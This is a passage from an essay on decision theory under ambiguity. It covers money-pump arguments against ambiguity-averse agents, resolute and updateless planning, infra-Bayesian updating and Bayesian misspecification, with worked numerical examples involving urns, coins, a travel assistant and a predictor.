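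The urn's set of priors fails this test. The prior P, with no red balls, gives a 1/3 chance of hearing "not yellow". The prior Q, with no yellow balls, gives a 1/3 chance of black after that announcement. Multiplying these two chances gives black a probability of 1/9, but the agent knows that it is 1/3. If we add all such combinations to the set, the probability of black ranges from 1/9 to 1. The red-or-yellow bet then has a worst case of 0, the black-or-yellow bet is still worth 10/3, and the agent plans to bet on black from the start. It no longer changes its mind, but it also no longer makes one of Ellsberg's choices, and it treats the number of black balls as unknown even though it has been told the number. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should work for every sequence of information.

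Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and relies on foresight. He argues that an agent that pays not to hear the announcement is paying to commit itself to a bet, not to avoid information. If it waits for the announcement, it learns more, but its later preferences decide the bet instead of its present ones. If it could commit itself now to betting on red, it would not mind hearing the announcement, since it would hold the same red-or-yellow bet either way. He compares this with a person who takes an even chance of 10 or nothing over a sure 2. The choice does not show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also pays more on average.

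Siniscalchi then changes the problem so that the information is useful. An agent that chooses without hearing the announcement can have either black or yellow, or red alone. An agent that hears it first can take the prize on yellow if the ball is yellow and still bet on either color if it is not. If the agent could commit, it would value hearing the announcement at 20/3, against 10/3 for choosing without it. Because it can't, it will bet on black after "not yellow", so the value falls back to 10/3 and the information is worth nothing to it. He also reports a richer example in which the information keeps part of its value.

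The original urn example also supports him. If the agent were told the ball's exact color before choosing between the two-color bets, it could always pick a winning one. It would pay up to 10/3 to be told, so it does not simply dislike information, even though it would pay just as much to avoid hearing only whether the ball is yellow.

Siniscalchi argues that a theorist should let the agent think over its preferences for as long as it likes and then accept what it settles on. By then, the agent has already had the chance to change its model. If its preferences still conflict, calling them embarrassing only expresses the theorist's own taste.

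Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, credited the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. This is a substantial concession, but it concerns only the source of an agent's first beliefs. Even an agent with no good grounds for any single prior could be foolish to pay to remain ignorant.

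Siniscalchi's appeal to reflection is more persuasive for people than for machines. A person may still have both preferences after much thought and be unable to give up either. A designer who finds a conflict between an agent's planning and its updating does not have to accept it, because the updating rule is software and can be changed. But Siniscalchi is right that removing the conflict has a drawback, since the designer must either let ruled-out states affect the agent's choices or restrict its attitudes to ambiguity.

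### A pump for almost any ambiguity-averse agent

Several theorists have tried to show that no theory of ambiguity aversion can avoid the kind of problem that the two-stage urn illustrates. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (Seidenfeld 1988) considers agents that rank all their options but violate independence, the standard rule about mixtures that Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed. It shows that such agents can make a series of choices whose result they regarded, at the outset, as worse than something they could have guaranteed. *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton 1993) replaces Savage's sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency and keeps his other axioms, slightly modified. It proves that the agent must still have a single probability distribution.

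Each result depends on conditions that an ambiguity-averse agent might not meet. Seidenfeld's agents reason backward from the end of the decision problem and assume that they would choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Epstein and Le Breton assume that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events an agent prefers to bet on. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*) gives a much simpler proof that requires neither condition.

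The example uses two propositions, H and U. The agent's evidence about H is relatively clear, and its evidence about U is ambiguous. H might be that a fair coin lands heads, and U that there is life on other planets. The agent is ambiguity-averse in the sense that it prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and a bet against H to a bet against U. Let S be the proposition that H and U are either both true or both false. With a prize of 100, the four bets pay as follows.

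| Bet | H and U both true (S) | Both false (S) | Only H true (not S) | Only U true (not S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On H | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On U | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Against H | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Against U | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the agent learns that S is true. In the two remaining columns, the bet on H pays the same as the bet on U, and the bet against H pays the same as the bet against U. If the agent considers only those columns, it loses both of its original preferences and becomes indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

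Suppose instead that the agent learns that S is false. Now a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. If the agent still prefers the bet on H to the bet on U, it must also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, which reverses its other original preference. So there is at least one original preference that the agent will lose whether it learns that S is true or that S is false. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal, because the agent knows in advance that it will stop preferring one bet to another whatever it learns about S.

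The proof does not use a set of priors, a worst case or a probability. It therefore applies to any theory of ambiguity aversion that meets its conditions, including the maxmin rule, rules that average the best and worst cases, and models in which the agent has probabilities over probabilities.

### The pump with numbers

Let H be heads on a fair coin, and let U be an event independent of the coin, with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7. A maxmin agent values a bet on or against H at 50, and a bet on or against U at 30.

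The coin and U match with probability 1/2 whatever p is. If the agent learns that they match, heads is as likely as U, so the probability of heads is p. If it learns that they differ, the probability of heads is 1 − p. In both cases, a probability that was exactly 0.5 becomes a range from 0.3 to 0.7.

Philosophers and statisticians call it dilation when the agent's range of probabilities for an event widens whichever answer it receives. This is odd because the agent can be certain beforehand that the evidence will make its opinion about the coin vaguer.

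| Bet | Value now | Value after learning S | Value after learning not-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| On U | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| On H | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| On H, less 1 | 49 | 29 | 29 |
| On H, less 2 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The agent starts with a bet on H, minus 1, perhaps because it has agreed to pay a fee of 1 for it. A trader then offers the agent a choice. If it pays another 1, it keeps the bet and hears nothing further. If it declines, the trader will tell it whether S is true and then offer to exchange its bet for a bet on U with no fee.

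The agent foresees that, whichever answer it hears, it will value its own bet at 29 and the bet on U at 30, so it will accept the exchange. Declining the first offer therefore means ending up with the bet on U, which it now values at 30. Paying leaves it with a bet it now values at 48, so it pays. It would have been better off by 1 in every state if it had declined the first offer and then refused the exchange. This is a money pump, and the agent would have paid up to 19.

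Without the fee that the agent starts with, the bets on H and on U would be tied at 30 after the announcement, and the agent might keep the bet on H. Elga and Gustafsson call a bet "soured" when it has a small penalty attached, and they assume that some penalty is small enough not to change the agent's original preference.

An agent with a single value for p would want to hear whether S is true. Suppose it thinks p is 0.4. If it learns that S is true, it accepts the exchange, since the bet on U pays whenever its own bet would and has no fee. If it learns that S is false, it keeps its own bet, which it values at 59, over the bet on U, which it values at 40. On average it expects 49.5, half a unit more than its bet is worth now. The gain is at least as large for every other value of p from 0.3 to 0.7. Hearing the answer and acting on it therefore has a higher expected value under every prior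 in the maxmin agent's set, yet that agent pays to avoid hearing it.

This example also supports Siniscalchi's diagnosis. If the maxmin agent could commit to exchanging the bet after S and keeping it after not-S, the plan would be worth 49.5 under every prior in its set. The agent would then welcome the announcement too, because it would gain half a unit from it. Without the ability to commit, the announcement leaves the agent 19 units worse off.

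Agents that do not look ahead can also lose money. Elga and Gustafsson give a second sequence of trades for an agent that assumes it will follow its plans, or that treats each trade as its last. Suppose this agent starts the coin example with a bet on U, worth 30. It exchanges this for a bet on H minus 2, worth 48. Once it learns whether S is true, that bet is worth only 28, so it exchanges it for a bet on U minus 1, worth 29. It now has the bet it started with, but has lost 1.

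### Which agents escape

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, had claimed earlier that ambiguity-averse agents cannot be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson's proof is valid, so an ambiguity-averse agent can escape its conclusion only by violating one of its several assumptions.

The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two acts, both before and after it learns something. Some theories of ambiguity drop this assumption and allow the agent to neither prefer one of two bets nor be indifferent between them. Such an agent might see no reason to exchange its bet after the announcement. Seidenfeld preferred this solution. An *Editors note* in the journal that published his article summarizes his argument that abandoning independence leads to a kind of incoherence over time, while one specific proposal for abandoning a complete ranking, by the philosopher Isaac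 Levi, does not. Gustafsson disagrees and has argued elsewhere that agents with incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped.

The argument depends most on the assumption of fact-based updating. Elga and Gustafsson defend it with a lottery in which someone draws a number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number was either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on 5 and on 18. Fact-based updating restricts only what the agent prefers after it learns something, whereas the sure-thing principle restricts what it prefers beforehand. A maxmin agent that updates each prior separately satisfies fact-based updating. Agents that reject fact-based updating in order to keep to their plans need a separate discussion.

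The pump works only if the agent is also willing to give up something to avoid ambiguity. If the agent uses ambiguity only to break exact ties, any penalty for avoiding ambiguity, however small, changes its preference, and the pump fails. Elga and Gustafsson do not count such an agent as ambiguity-averse, because some ordinary expected-utility maximizer would behave in the same way. The language models that nearly always chose the urn with stated odds may be agents of this kind. If so, the proof does not apply to them.

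With the labels H and U swapped, the proof also covers ambiguity-seeking agents, which prefer the unknown odds. A designer therefore cannot avoid the pump by making an agent ambiguity-seeking instead of ambiguity-averse. Among agents that rank all their options, update on facts alone and look ahead, only those indifferent to ambiguity are safe from this pump.

Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if being vulnerable to a money pump is a sign of irrationality. They add that one would also have to show that suitable agents without ambiguity aversion cannot be pumped, since a flaw shared by every agent is no reason to prefer one kind to another. One would also have to answer the many objections to treating exploitable agents as irrational.

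Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* partly meets both demands. He argues that expected-utility maximizers with foresight avoid exploitation even when the series of offers is infinite, and he replies to the objection that a rational agent would stick to its plan. Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* gives its own argument for expected utility, based on sequential choices, but acknowledges that some philosophers deny that sure losses are important.

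A sure loss can be evidence of a fault even if it never happens. The agent that pays to avoid the announcement has preferences before learning that conflict with its preferences afterwards, and the trader's fee is only a measure of that conflict. But the conflict does not show that the agent should give up its preference for known odds. The sequence of trades is better evidence against combining ambiguity aversion with fact-based updating than against ambiguity aversion alone.

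### Would anyone offer such trades?

A trader could pump a deployed agent only if the agent held a bet with known odds and believed the announcement about whether the coin and the ambiguous event match. The trader would also have to know whether they match, or be able to find out, and be ready to offer the exchange afterwards. If the agent has no later choice to make, the announcement does it no harm, and the agent won't pay to avoid hearing it. An operator could therefore stop the pump by blocking the exchange.

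The bets also have to be settled eventually. This is possible for a coin or a share price, but hard for many of the questions on which an artificial agent has the least evidence. For example, if an assistant does not know which of two reward functions its users would endorse on reflection, nobody may ever be able to settle a bet on the answer.

The possible losses are also limited, because in each round a trader can take at most the difference between the agent's values for the bet on H and the bet on U, which is 20 in the example. If p ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, the difference would be 1. However, a trader who found the right sequence by experimenting on one copy of a deployed program could use it on all the others. If 10,000 copies each paid a fee of 1, they would lose 10,000 in total.

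Strangers who offer bets are more likely to exploit an agent simply by knowing something it does not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the game theorist Roger Myerson's remark that people usually offer to make bets only when they have "some special information or beliefs". They suggest that people learn from such encounters to avoid unknown odds, then wrongly apply the habit to an experimenter's urn, where nobody can manipulate the odds. Siniscalchi doubts that this explains so many experiments in so many countries. Even if he is right, the suggestion is relevant to agents that trade with strangers, because for them the habit would often be correct. But an agent with a single prior can also be wary of strangers, by treating the offer itself as evidence that the bet is bad.

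The preference reversal can do harm even without a trader. For example, a travel assistant might have to book one of two hotels. Its records show that a third of the users who send this request are going to a conference. The others are visiting relatives or on vacation, in unknown proportions. The first hotel suits conference guests and vacationers. The second suits people visiting relatives and is slightly worse than the first for vacationers.

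| Hotel | Conference (1/3) | Relatives (0 to 2/3) | Vacation (0 to 2/3) | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| Suburban | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

If the assistant books at once, it takes the suburban hotel, worth 6. It could first ask the user whether this is a vacation. If the user says yes, the assistant will book downtown and gain 1. But if the user says no, it will also switch to the downtown hotel, as the agent at the urn switched to black. An assistant with foresight sees that it would book downtown after either answer. It values the downtown hotel at only 10/3, so it does not ask.

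An assistant with a single prior could only gain by asking this question. A maxmin assistant would also ask it if it could commit to the suburban hotel after a "no", because that plan is worth 20/3. The maxmin assistant would also ask whether the trip is for a conference, because it would then know which hotel is sure to suit the user. So it avoids questions whose answers would settle part of its uncertainty and expose it to the rest, rather than avoiding its users in general.

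This is a more serious problem for a designer than the trader is. An operator can see fees of 1 in the accounts and block the exchange, but a question that the assistant never asks leaves no record. Engineers who build agents to learn what people want from feedback also usually count on the agents to accept free feedback.

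## Agents built to keep to their first plan

The travel assistant avoids a useful question because it foresees how it will choose after hearing the answer. A designer can remove this problem by building the agent to choose a whole plan at the start, with an action for every answer it might hear, and then follow it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Researchers who study artificial agents call a closely related approach updateless choice, in which the agent picks a policy using the beliefs it had before any evidence arrived and never chooses again from its later beliefs.

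An agent built to keep to its first plan can be as ambiguity-averse as before when it compares plans. It gives up fact-based updating instead, because outcomes in states it has ruled out still affect what it does. Elga and Gustafsson's proof assumes fact-based updating, which they call Learning Elimination, so the proof does not apply to this agent.

A programmer can write an artificial agent's code so that it keeps to its plan, whereas a person can only resolve to do so. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes a person's keeping to a plan as a matter of self-control, which varies from person to person and is usually weaker over longer periods.

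### How a plan defeats the pump

In the coin example, the agent holds a bet on heads with a fee of 1. It can pay another 1 to hear nothing further, or it can decline to pay, learn whether S is true (whether the coin and U match), and then either keep its bet or exchange it for one on U. The agent therefore has five possible plans, and p is again the probability of U.

| Plan | Value if p = 0.3 | Value if p = 0.7 | Worst case |
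|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Decline, then always keep the bet | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Decline, then always exchange | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Decline, then exchange only if S is true | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Decline, then exchange only if S is false | 29.5 | 69.5 | 29.5 |

The agent with foresight could choose only between paying and always exchanging. An agent that keeps to its plans can choose any row of the table, so it declines to pay and plans to exchange only if S is true.

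If S is false, the agent must keep its own bet under the plan, even though, judged on the remaining states alone, that bet is now worth 29 and the bet on U is worth 30. The designer could store the plan and make the agent obey it. Several theorists have instead changed how the agent updates, so that it prefers the planned action after updating.

### Dropping the priors that would upset the plan

In 2007 the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed an updating rule, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss. Under this rule, an agent first works out its best plan. When it learns something, it discards the priors that would make it abandon the plan, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule.

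If the agent in the coin example learns that S is false, high values of p are bad for its own bet. Suppose it discards every p above 0.68. The worst case for its own bet then rises from 29 to 31 while the bet on U stays at 30, so the agent keeps its bet. If it learns that S is true, it discards nothing, because exchanging is better for every p.

The agent then allows that p might be 0.7 after one answer but not after the other, although neither answer is evidence about p.

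### Carrying past bets forward

The 2012 LessWrong post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* gives another method. The agent describes each event by a pair of probabilities and values a bet at the lower of the two. If p is either 0.7 or 0.3, the pair is (0.7, 0.3) for the event U, (0.3, 0.7) for its opposite, and (0.5, 0.5) for heads.

The post compares a bet on heads to a matched pair of boots, a bet on U to two left boots, and a bet against U to two right boots. Someone who already has an unmatched left boot will pay more for a right one. Similarly, this agent will pay more for a bet against U if it already holds a bet on U.

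News can turn a matched pair into an unmatched one. When the agent learns that S is false, the value of its own bet goes from (49, 49) to (29, 69). The post's rule cancels this change in exposure by adding a correction of (+20, −20), which the post calls a virtual interval, to the agent's own bet and to anything it might take in exchange. Its own bet is again worth (49, 49), while the bet on U goes from (70, 30) to (90, 10). The agent keeps its own bet because its lower value is 49, compared with 10 for the bet on U. If S is true, the correction is (−20, +20). The bet on U is then worth (50, 50), so the agent exchanges its own bet for it and gains 1.

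The correction, which the post calls "the ghost of a departed bet", depends on how the agent came to hold its bet. In the post's example, with the colors changed to match the earlier urn, red and yellow each have a chance between 2/9 and 4/9 of being drawn. One agent buys a ticket that pays 9 if the ball is red. Another buys a ticket that pays 9 on red if a coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails, which is worth exactly 3. The coin lands heads, so both agents now hold a 9-unit bet on red. Someone then offers to exchange each agent's bet for a new coin toss between red and yellow. The agent that chose red outright accepts, because its ticket is worth only 2 in the worst case. The agent that got red by a coin toss refuses, because the first toss still counts as its hedge.

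One commenter objected that an agent that can't be money-pumped is merely consistent, and that consistently wrong choices still lose utility. The objection is fair, because the method prevents a particular kind of loss but gives no reason to start with a pair of probabilities instead of one.

### The infra-Bayesian offset

Infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions judged by their worst case. Aryal and colleagues set out its update rule and implemented it in a simple learning agent. Each member of the agent's set is a pair

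(λμ, b)

where μ is a probability distribution over everything that might happen, λ is a scale factor, and b is an offset, an amount of value added to the total. A plan with return f is worth λE_μ[f] + b according to that pair, and the agent judges the plan by the lowest such value in the set.

When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 in the states that fit the observation and 0 elsewhere, so μL is the part of the distribution on the states that fit. The return g is what the agent would have received under its plan. The term λμ((1 − L)g) is therefore the expected value of the branches that the agent has just ruled out, and the rule adds that value to the offset.

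In the coin example, λ starts at 1 and b at 0 for every p. Suppose the agent learns that S is false. It had planned to take the bet on U if S was true, and that branch contributed ½ × p × 100 = 50p to the plan's value, so the offset is now 50p.

| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own bet, remaining states only | 34.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Bet on U, remaining states only | 15 | 35 | 15 |
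| Offset | 15 | 35 | |
| Own bet plus offset | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Bet on U plus offset | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Without the offset, the agent would exchange, since 15 is more than 14.5. These values are half the earlier 30 and 29 because S had an even chance of being false. With the offset, the agent keeps its own bet. If S is true, the offset is 49.5 − 50p. Exchanging then comes to 49.5 and keeping the bet comes to 49, so the agent exchanges.

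The method works because nothing has left the calculation. If a plan f agrees with g in the ruled-out states, then

λμ(Lf) + λμ((1 − L)g) = λμ(f)

so the agent's later ranking of the plans it can still follow is the same as its first ranking. After each update the agent also rescales its values so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. This does not change the order of its options.

An agent with a single prior has only one offset, which adds the same amount to every option. The offset therefore doesn't affect its choices, and the agent does ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this in simulation and found that the agent made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian updater. Unlike a maxmin agent, a single-prior agent can therefore forget what might have happened without changing its choices.

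### A bet that depends on a cost already paid

Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the disadvantage of keeping to a plan with a variant of their two-stage urn. In this version, the agent must pay 3 in advance to be eligible for the prize of 10 on yellow. Whether or not it pays, the agent is then told whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on black or red as before.

| Plan | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball | Worst-case value |
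|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on red | −3 | 7 | 7 | 11/3 |
| Pay, then bet on black | 7 | −3 | 7 | 1/3 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A plan-keeping agent pays a price of 3 and later bets on red, but if the price is above 10/3, it does not pay and later bets on black. In both cases, once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same two bets on the same urn with the same evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say it should be embarrassed to let a sunk cost determine its bet, since ignoring sunk costs is one of the first lessons of an economics course.

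Hanany and Klibanoff's rule produces this behavior by discarding every prior that gives red a probability below 1/6. After the announcement, the remaining priors give red a probability of at least 1/3, which is just enough to make the agent indifferent between the two bets. Discarding slightly more priors makes the agent prefer red. An agent that did not pay discards no priors and thinks the probability of red might be 0.

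Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the agent's rule, asking, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?" They also call the rule circular, because an agent normally updates its beliefs to decide what to do, but this one must know what it planned to do before it can update.

However, "sunk cost" is a slightly unfair name for the agent's reason for betting on red. The 3 bought a prize on yellow, and that prize and the bet on red together hedged against the unknown proportion. If the agent had lost the 3 and received nothing for it, it would bet on black as before, since subtracting 3 from every outcome does not change a maxmin ranking. The plan to buy the prize and bet on red is worth 11/3 under every prior in the set. An agent that updates on facts alone and has foresight knows it would switch to black, so it doesn't pay, and its plan is worth 10/3 under every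 prior. Ignoring the lost prize therefore leaves it a third of a unit worse off on average, whatever the urn contains.

Each of the plan-keeper's choices also makes sense for some agent with a single prior. An agent that gives red a probability of 0.35 would pay 3 and bet on red, and one that gives it 0.3 would refuse to pay 4 and would bet on black. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. If an agent can also choose among plans by lottery, and its set of distributions includes all mixtures of its members, its best maxmin plan is always a best plan under at least one distribution in the set. So nobody could tell a plan-keeping agent from a Bayesian by watching it in a single decision problem. They differ across problems, because the prior that would explain the plan-keeper's choices shifts with the prices and prizes. The match within a problem answers the charge that the agent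 defeats its own aims within a plan, but the shifting prior supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's other complaint, that such an agent's "beliefs" respond to things other than evidence.

The agent's caution also depends on how much a plan covers. Suppose it makes both of Ellsberg's choices about the same ball and collects on both bets. A bet on black together with a bet on red or yellow pays 10 whatever the color, and so does a bet on red together with a bet on black or yellow. An agent that plans the two choices together is indifferent between these pairs, although it would strictly prefer the known odds if it faced either choice alone. A designer must therefore decide whether a plan covers one request, a whole conversation or everything the agent will ever do, and the agent may avoid different bets in each case.

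### Whether the agent still has a reason to follow the plan

The plan's higher value is a reason to adopt it, but may not be a reason to bet on red once the yellow prize has become impossible. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that no version of resolute choice gives the agent a reason to make that bet.

If the agent prefers the bet on U but keeps its own because the plan says so, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If it instead revises its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the pump by giving up the preferences that exposed it, which is what money-pump arguments recommend. The agent might also come to care about sticking to plans for its own sake, but he asks why merely having adopted a plan should matter once the reasons for adopting it are gone. A weaker policy of following the plan unless the agent prefers not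 to does not help here, because an agent that updates on facts alone does prefer the bet on U if S is false.

None of these descriptions quite fits the infra-Bayesian agent. It follows its preference when it keeps its own bet, and it has not revised its ranking of whole plans. Gustafsson would still object, because he holds that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision problem that the agent can still reach. Defenders of plan-keeping must reject this principle, so the dispute is about whether it is true.

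A popular counterexample to the principle, which the LessWrong post also uses, comes from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, but after the toss she would rather give it to the winner than toss again. The way the coin could have landed still seems to matter to her. Gustafsson replies that a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from a child getting it unfairly, so the mother need only care about outcomes. This reply defeats the analogy with the urn, where a prize of 10 is the same prize however the agent came to bet on it. But the reply only removes a counterexample, and someone who thinks an agent should keep its hedges after learning new information can still reject the principle.

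Gustafsson's remaining objection concerns agents that cannot deviate from their plans. He argues that binding oneself is a further option that the original problem did not contain. If it is available, someone could attach a high enough cost to it that the agent would not choose it, and the pump would work again. Rabinowicz rejects a similar objection for people. He writes that "a resolute agent is not a robot", since someone who carries out a plan makes a series of decisions and could depart from the plan at any of them. Planning therefore does not change the problem.

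The objection is stronger for an actual robot. If its code prevents it from deviating from its plan, the only real decision was to install that code. The designer made that decision, probably long before any trader appeared who could attach a cost to it. Gustafsson would then be right that the robot never faced the original problem. That matters for whether the robot's preferences are rational, but the designer still has the machine they wanted, one that does not pay to avoid information.

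Rabinowicz thinks resoluteness is desirable but not something rationality requires. The rational choice now depends on the agent's current beliefs and values. He compares an agent that changes its mind over time to a couple who share savings but make spending decisions separately. A bookmaker can profit from their disagreements even though neither is irrational. A designer who builds an agent to keep to its first plan is, in effect, making the couple decide together.

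Rabinowicz prefers a compromise that he calls wise choice, which he first proposed in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). The agent considers only the plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020), he adds that what is rational at a later stage may depend on the plan the agent adopted earlier. A machine with reliable code and memory can expect to carry out nearly any plan it adopts, but fewer if developers may retrain it or clear its memory halfway through.

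### What the agent must remember

Suppose the agent in the coin example declines to pay the fee because it is relying on its plan, and a restart then erases its offset but not the facts. It will now exchange its bet after either answer and end up with the bet on U, which it valued at 30 at the start. An agent that expected to change its mind would have paid the fee and had 48.

Storing a complete plan can take a lot of space. If an agent will hear the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, its plan has to cover about a million sequences of answers. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that an agent with a single prior can instead wait to see which situation arises and work out what to do only in that one.

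The methods that change the updating rule reduce what the agent must store. The 2012 method adds one running figure for the exposure of past bets. Aryal and colleagues' agent stores only the corner points of its set, which in the coin example are the pairs for p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, and updating never creates new ones. But the agent must still plan, because computing an offset requires working out what it would have done in the branch it has ruled out and how much that would have been worth. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent only on problems where each round starts afresh and left decisions with several linked steps to future work, so their experiments do not show how hard the planning would be.

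### When the plan left something out

If the travel assistant kept to its plan, it could ask whether the trip is a vacation and still book the suburban hotel after a "no". But suppose the assistant had considered only conferences, visits to relatives and vacations, and the user answers that she is having an operation and needs to stay near the hospital. If the assistant treats her answer as a "no", it books the suburban hotel because of a hedge that has nothing to do with her situation.

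If the assistant instead takes in the whole answer, it can't use the infra-Bayesian rule to choose a hotel. The answer had zero probability under every distribution in its set, so λμL is zero, only the offset remains, and every hotel gets the same value. The assistant has to form new hypotheses and a new plan. An agent with a single prior has a similar problem, because Bayes' rule is undefined for an event with zero probability, but it can carry on as before once it has a new prior. The plan-keeping assistant must also decide what to do with its old offsets, which it computed from hypotheses it now knows were incomplete. If it keeps them, estimates it no longer trusts will influence its choice of hotel. If it drops them, it updates on facts alone for that step, and anyone who can surprise it can make it abandon its plan.

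Such surprises may be common in the situations where an agent is ambiguity-averse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite two studies of a class of ambiguity models, one by Gilboa and Schmeidler and one by the economist Sujoy Mukerji. Both trace the ambiguity to states that are relevant to the decision but missing from the model. Such an agent doesn't know the odds because its list of possibilities is incomplete, and it plans from the same list.

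## A bet against a predictor the agent cannot model

The travel assistant had no plan for the hospital visitor because its hypotheses did not include her. A model is misspecified when its hypotheses do not include the true environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the opposite assumption "realizability", meaning that the agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. An agent that keeps to one policy will eventually make accurate predictions if realizability holds, but may never do so if it fails. That risk is the main argument for building learning agents that use sets of distributions.

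### How a single prior can stay wrong

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that watches a series of coin flips. It assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and starts out treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, Laplace's rule of succession gives

P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the rule settles at 1/2, and no fixed bias does better. But suppose they come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on.

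| Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At every switch, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to disappear for a whole block. More data makes it more confident but no more accurate. After about a million flips, it is almost certain that the coin's chance of heads is within 0.002 of 1/3, but the next million flips are all heads.

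Such errors need not be expensive. If the agent bet at even money on whichever outcome it thought likelier, it would lose for roughly the first third of each block and win for the rest. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which an agent with a misspecified model does lose on average. In each round the agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 90% and 40%. A 40% chance fits the flips better than a 90% chance, so the agent ends up always betting on tails. It loses an average of 0.2 per round, when it could have lost nothing by staying out.

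*Embedded Agency* points out that Bayesian reasoning can make sense without realizability if we treat the hypotheses as experts and their probabilities as the agent's trust in them. The agent then predicts almost as well as its best expert. In Lanzani's example, however, following the expert with the best predictions loses money.

### The two-question bet

Gelb's main example adds a predictor that knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can foresee how the agent would bet on each. The four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. The predictor picks one question to ask, and the agent can bet yes, bet no or refuse. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

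A Bayesian agent that sees no link between the choice of question and the answer values either bet at

1/2 × 1.1 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.05

and therefore bets. Suppose it would say yes to both questions.

| True answers | Question the predictor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Either | +1.1 |
| Yes, no | The second | −1 |
| No, yes | The first | −1 |
| No, no | Either | −1 |

Its actual average is

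1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

Any other pair of replies would do equally badly, because both replies are right in only one of the four cases. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. The term is a little loose here, since the agent still wins a quarter of the rounds and is sure to lose only in the long run.

In Gelb's account, the maxmin agent's set of priors covers every way the predictor's choice might depend on the answers. If the agent plans to say yes to both questions, the worst prior is the one in the table, so the plan is worth −0.475. A plan to bet only on the first question is worth −0.5, because the predictor might ask that question exactly when the agent would get it wrong. Refusing is worth 0 under every prior, so the agent refuses.

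The agent could do better by tossing a coin, as could the patient choosing between two untried drugs. Suppose the agent can toss the coin after hearing the question, and the predictor cannot foresee the result. The agent will then be right half the time however the predictor picks, so answering by coin toss is worth 0.05 under every distribution in the set. Gelb's agent has to refuse only because the predictor can foresee everything the agent might do.

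### What a Bayesian must give up to escape

The Bayesian can escape by adding a hostile predictor to its hypotheses. Let w be the probability it gives to this hypothesis, and suppose that otherwise the question is a random pick. The bet is then worth

0.05 × (1 − w) − 0.475 × w = 0.05 − 0.525w

which is negative once w exceeds about 9.5%. A Bayesian that starts with w at 1% and learns the result of each bet would stop betting after about 20 rounds on average, having lost roughly 10.

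According to Gelb, the agent must stop assuming that its bet does not influence the correct answer. As long as it assumes this, it will always bet, because for any question either yes or no must have a probability of at least 1/2, so one of the two bets is worth at least 0.05. Under the hostile hypothesis, the correct answer is probably the opposite of whatever the agent bets.

Gelb considers this an odd causal structure for an agent to believe in. It is less odd than it sounds, because the predictor foresaw the bet and chose the question accordingly, so we should expect the bet and the correct answer to be correlated. But the Bayesian has to evaluate its replies to both questions together, as a policy that the predictor has already foreseen. If it waits for the question and then considers only whether yes is more likely than no, it will bet.

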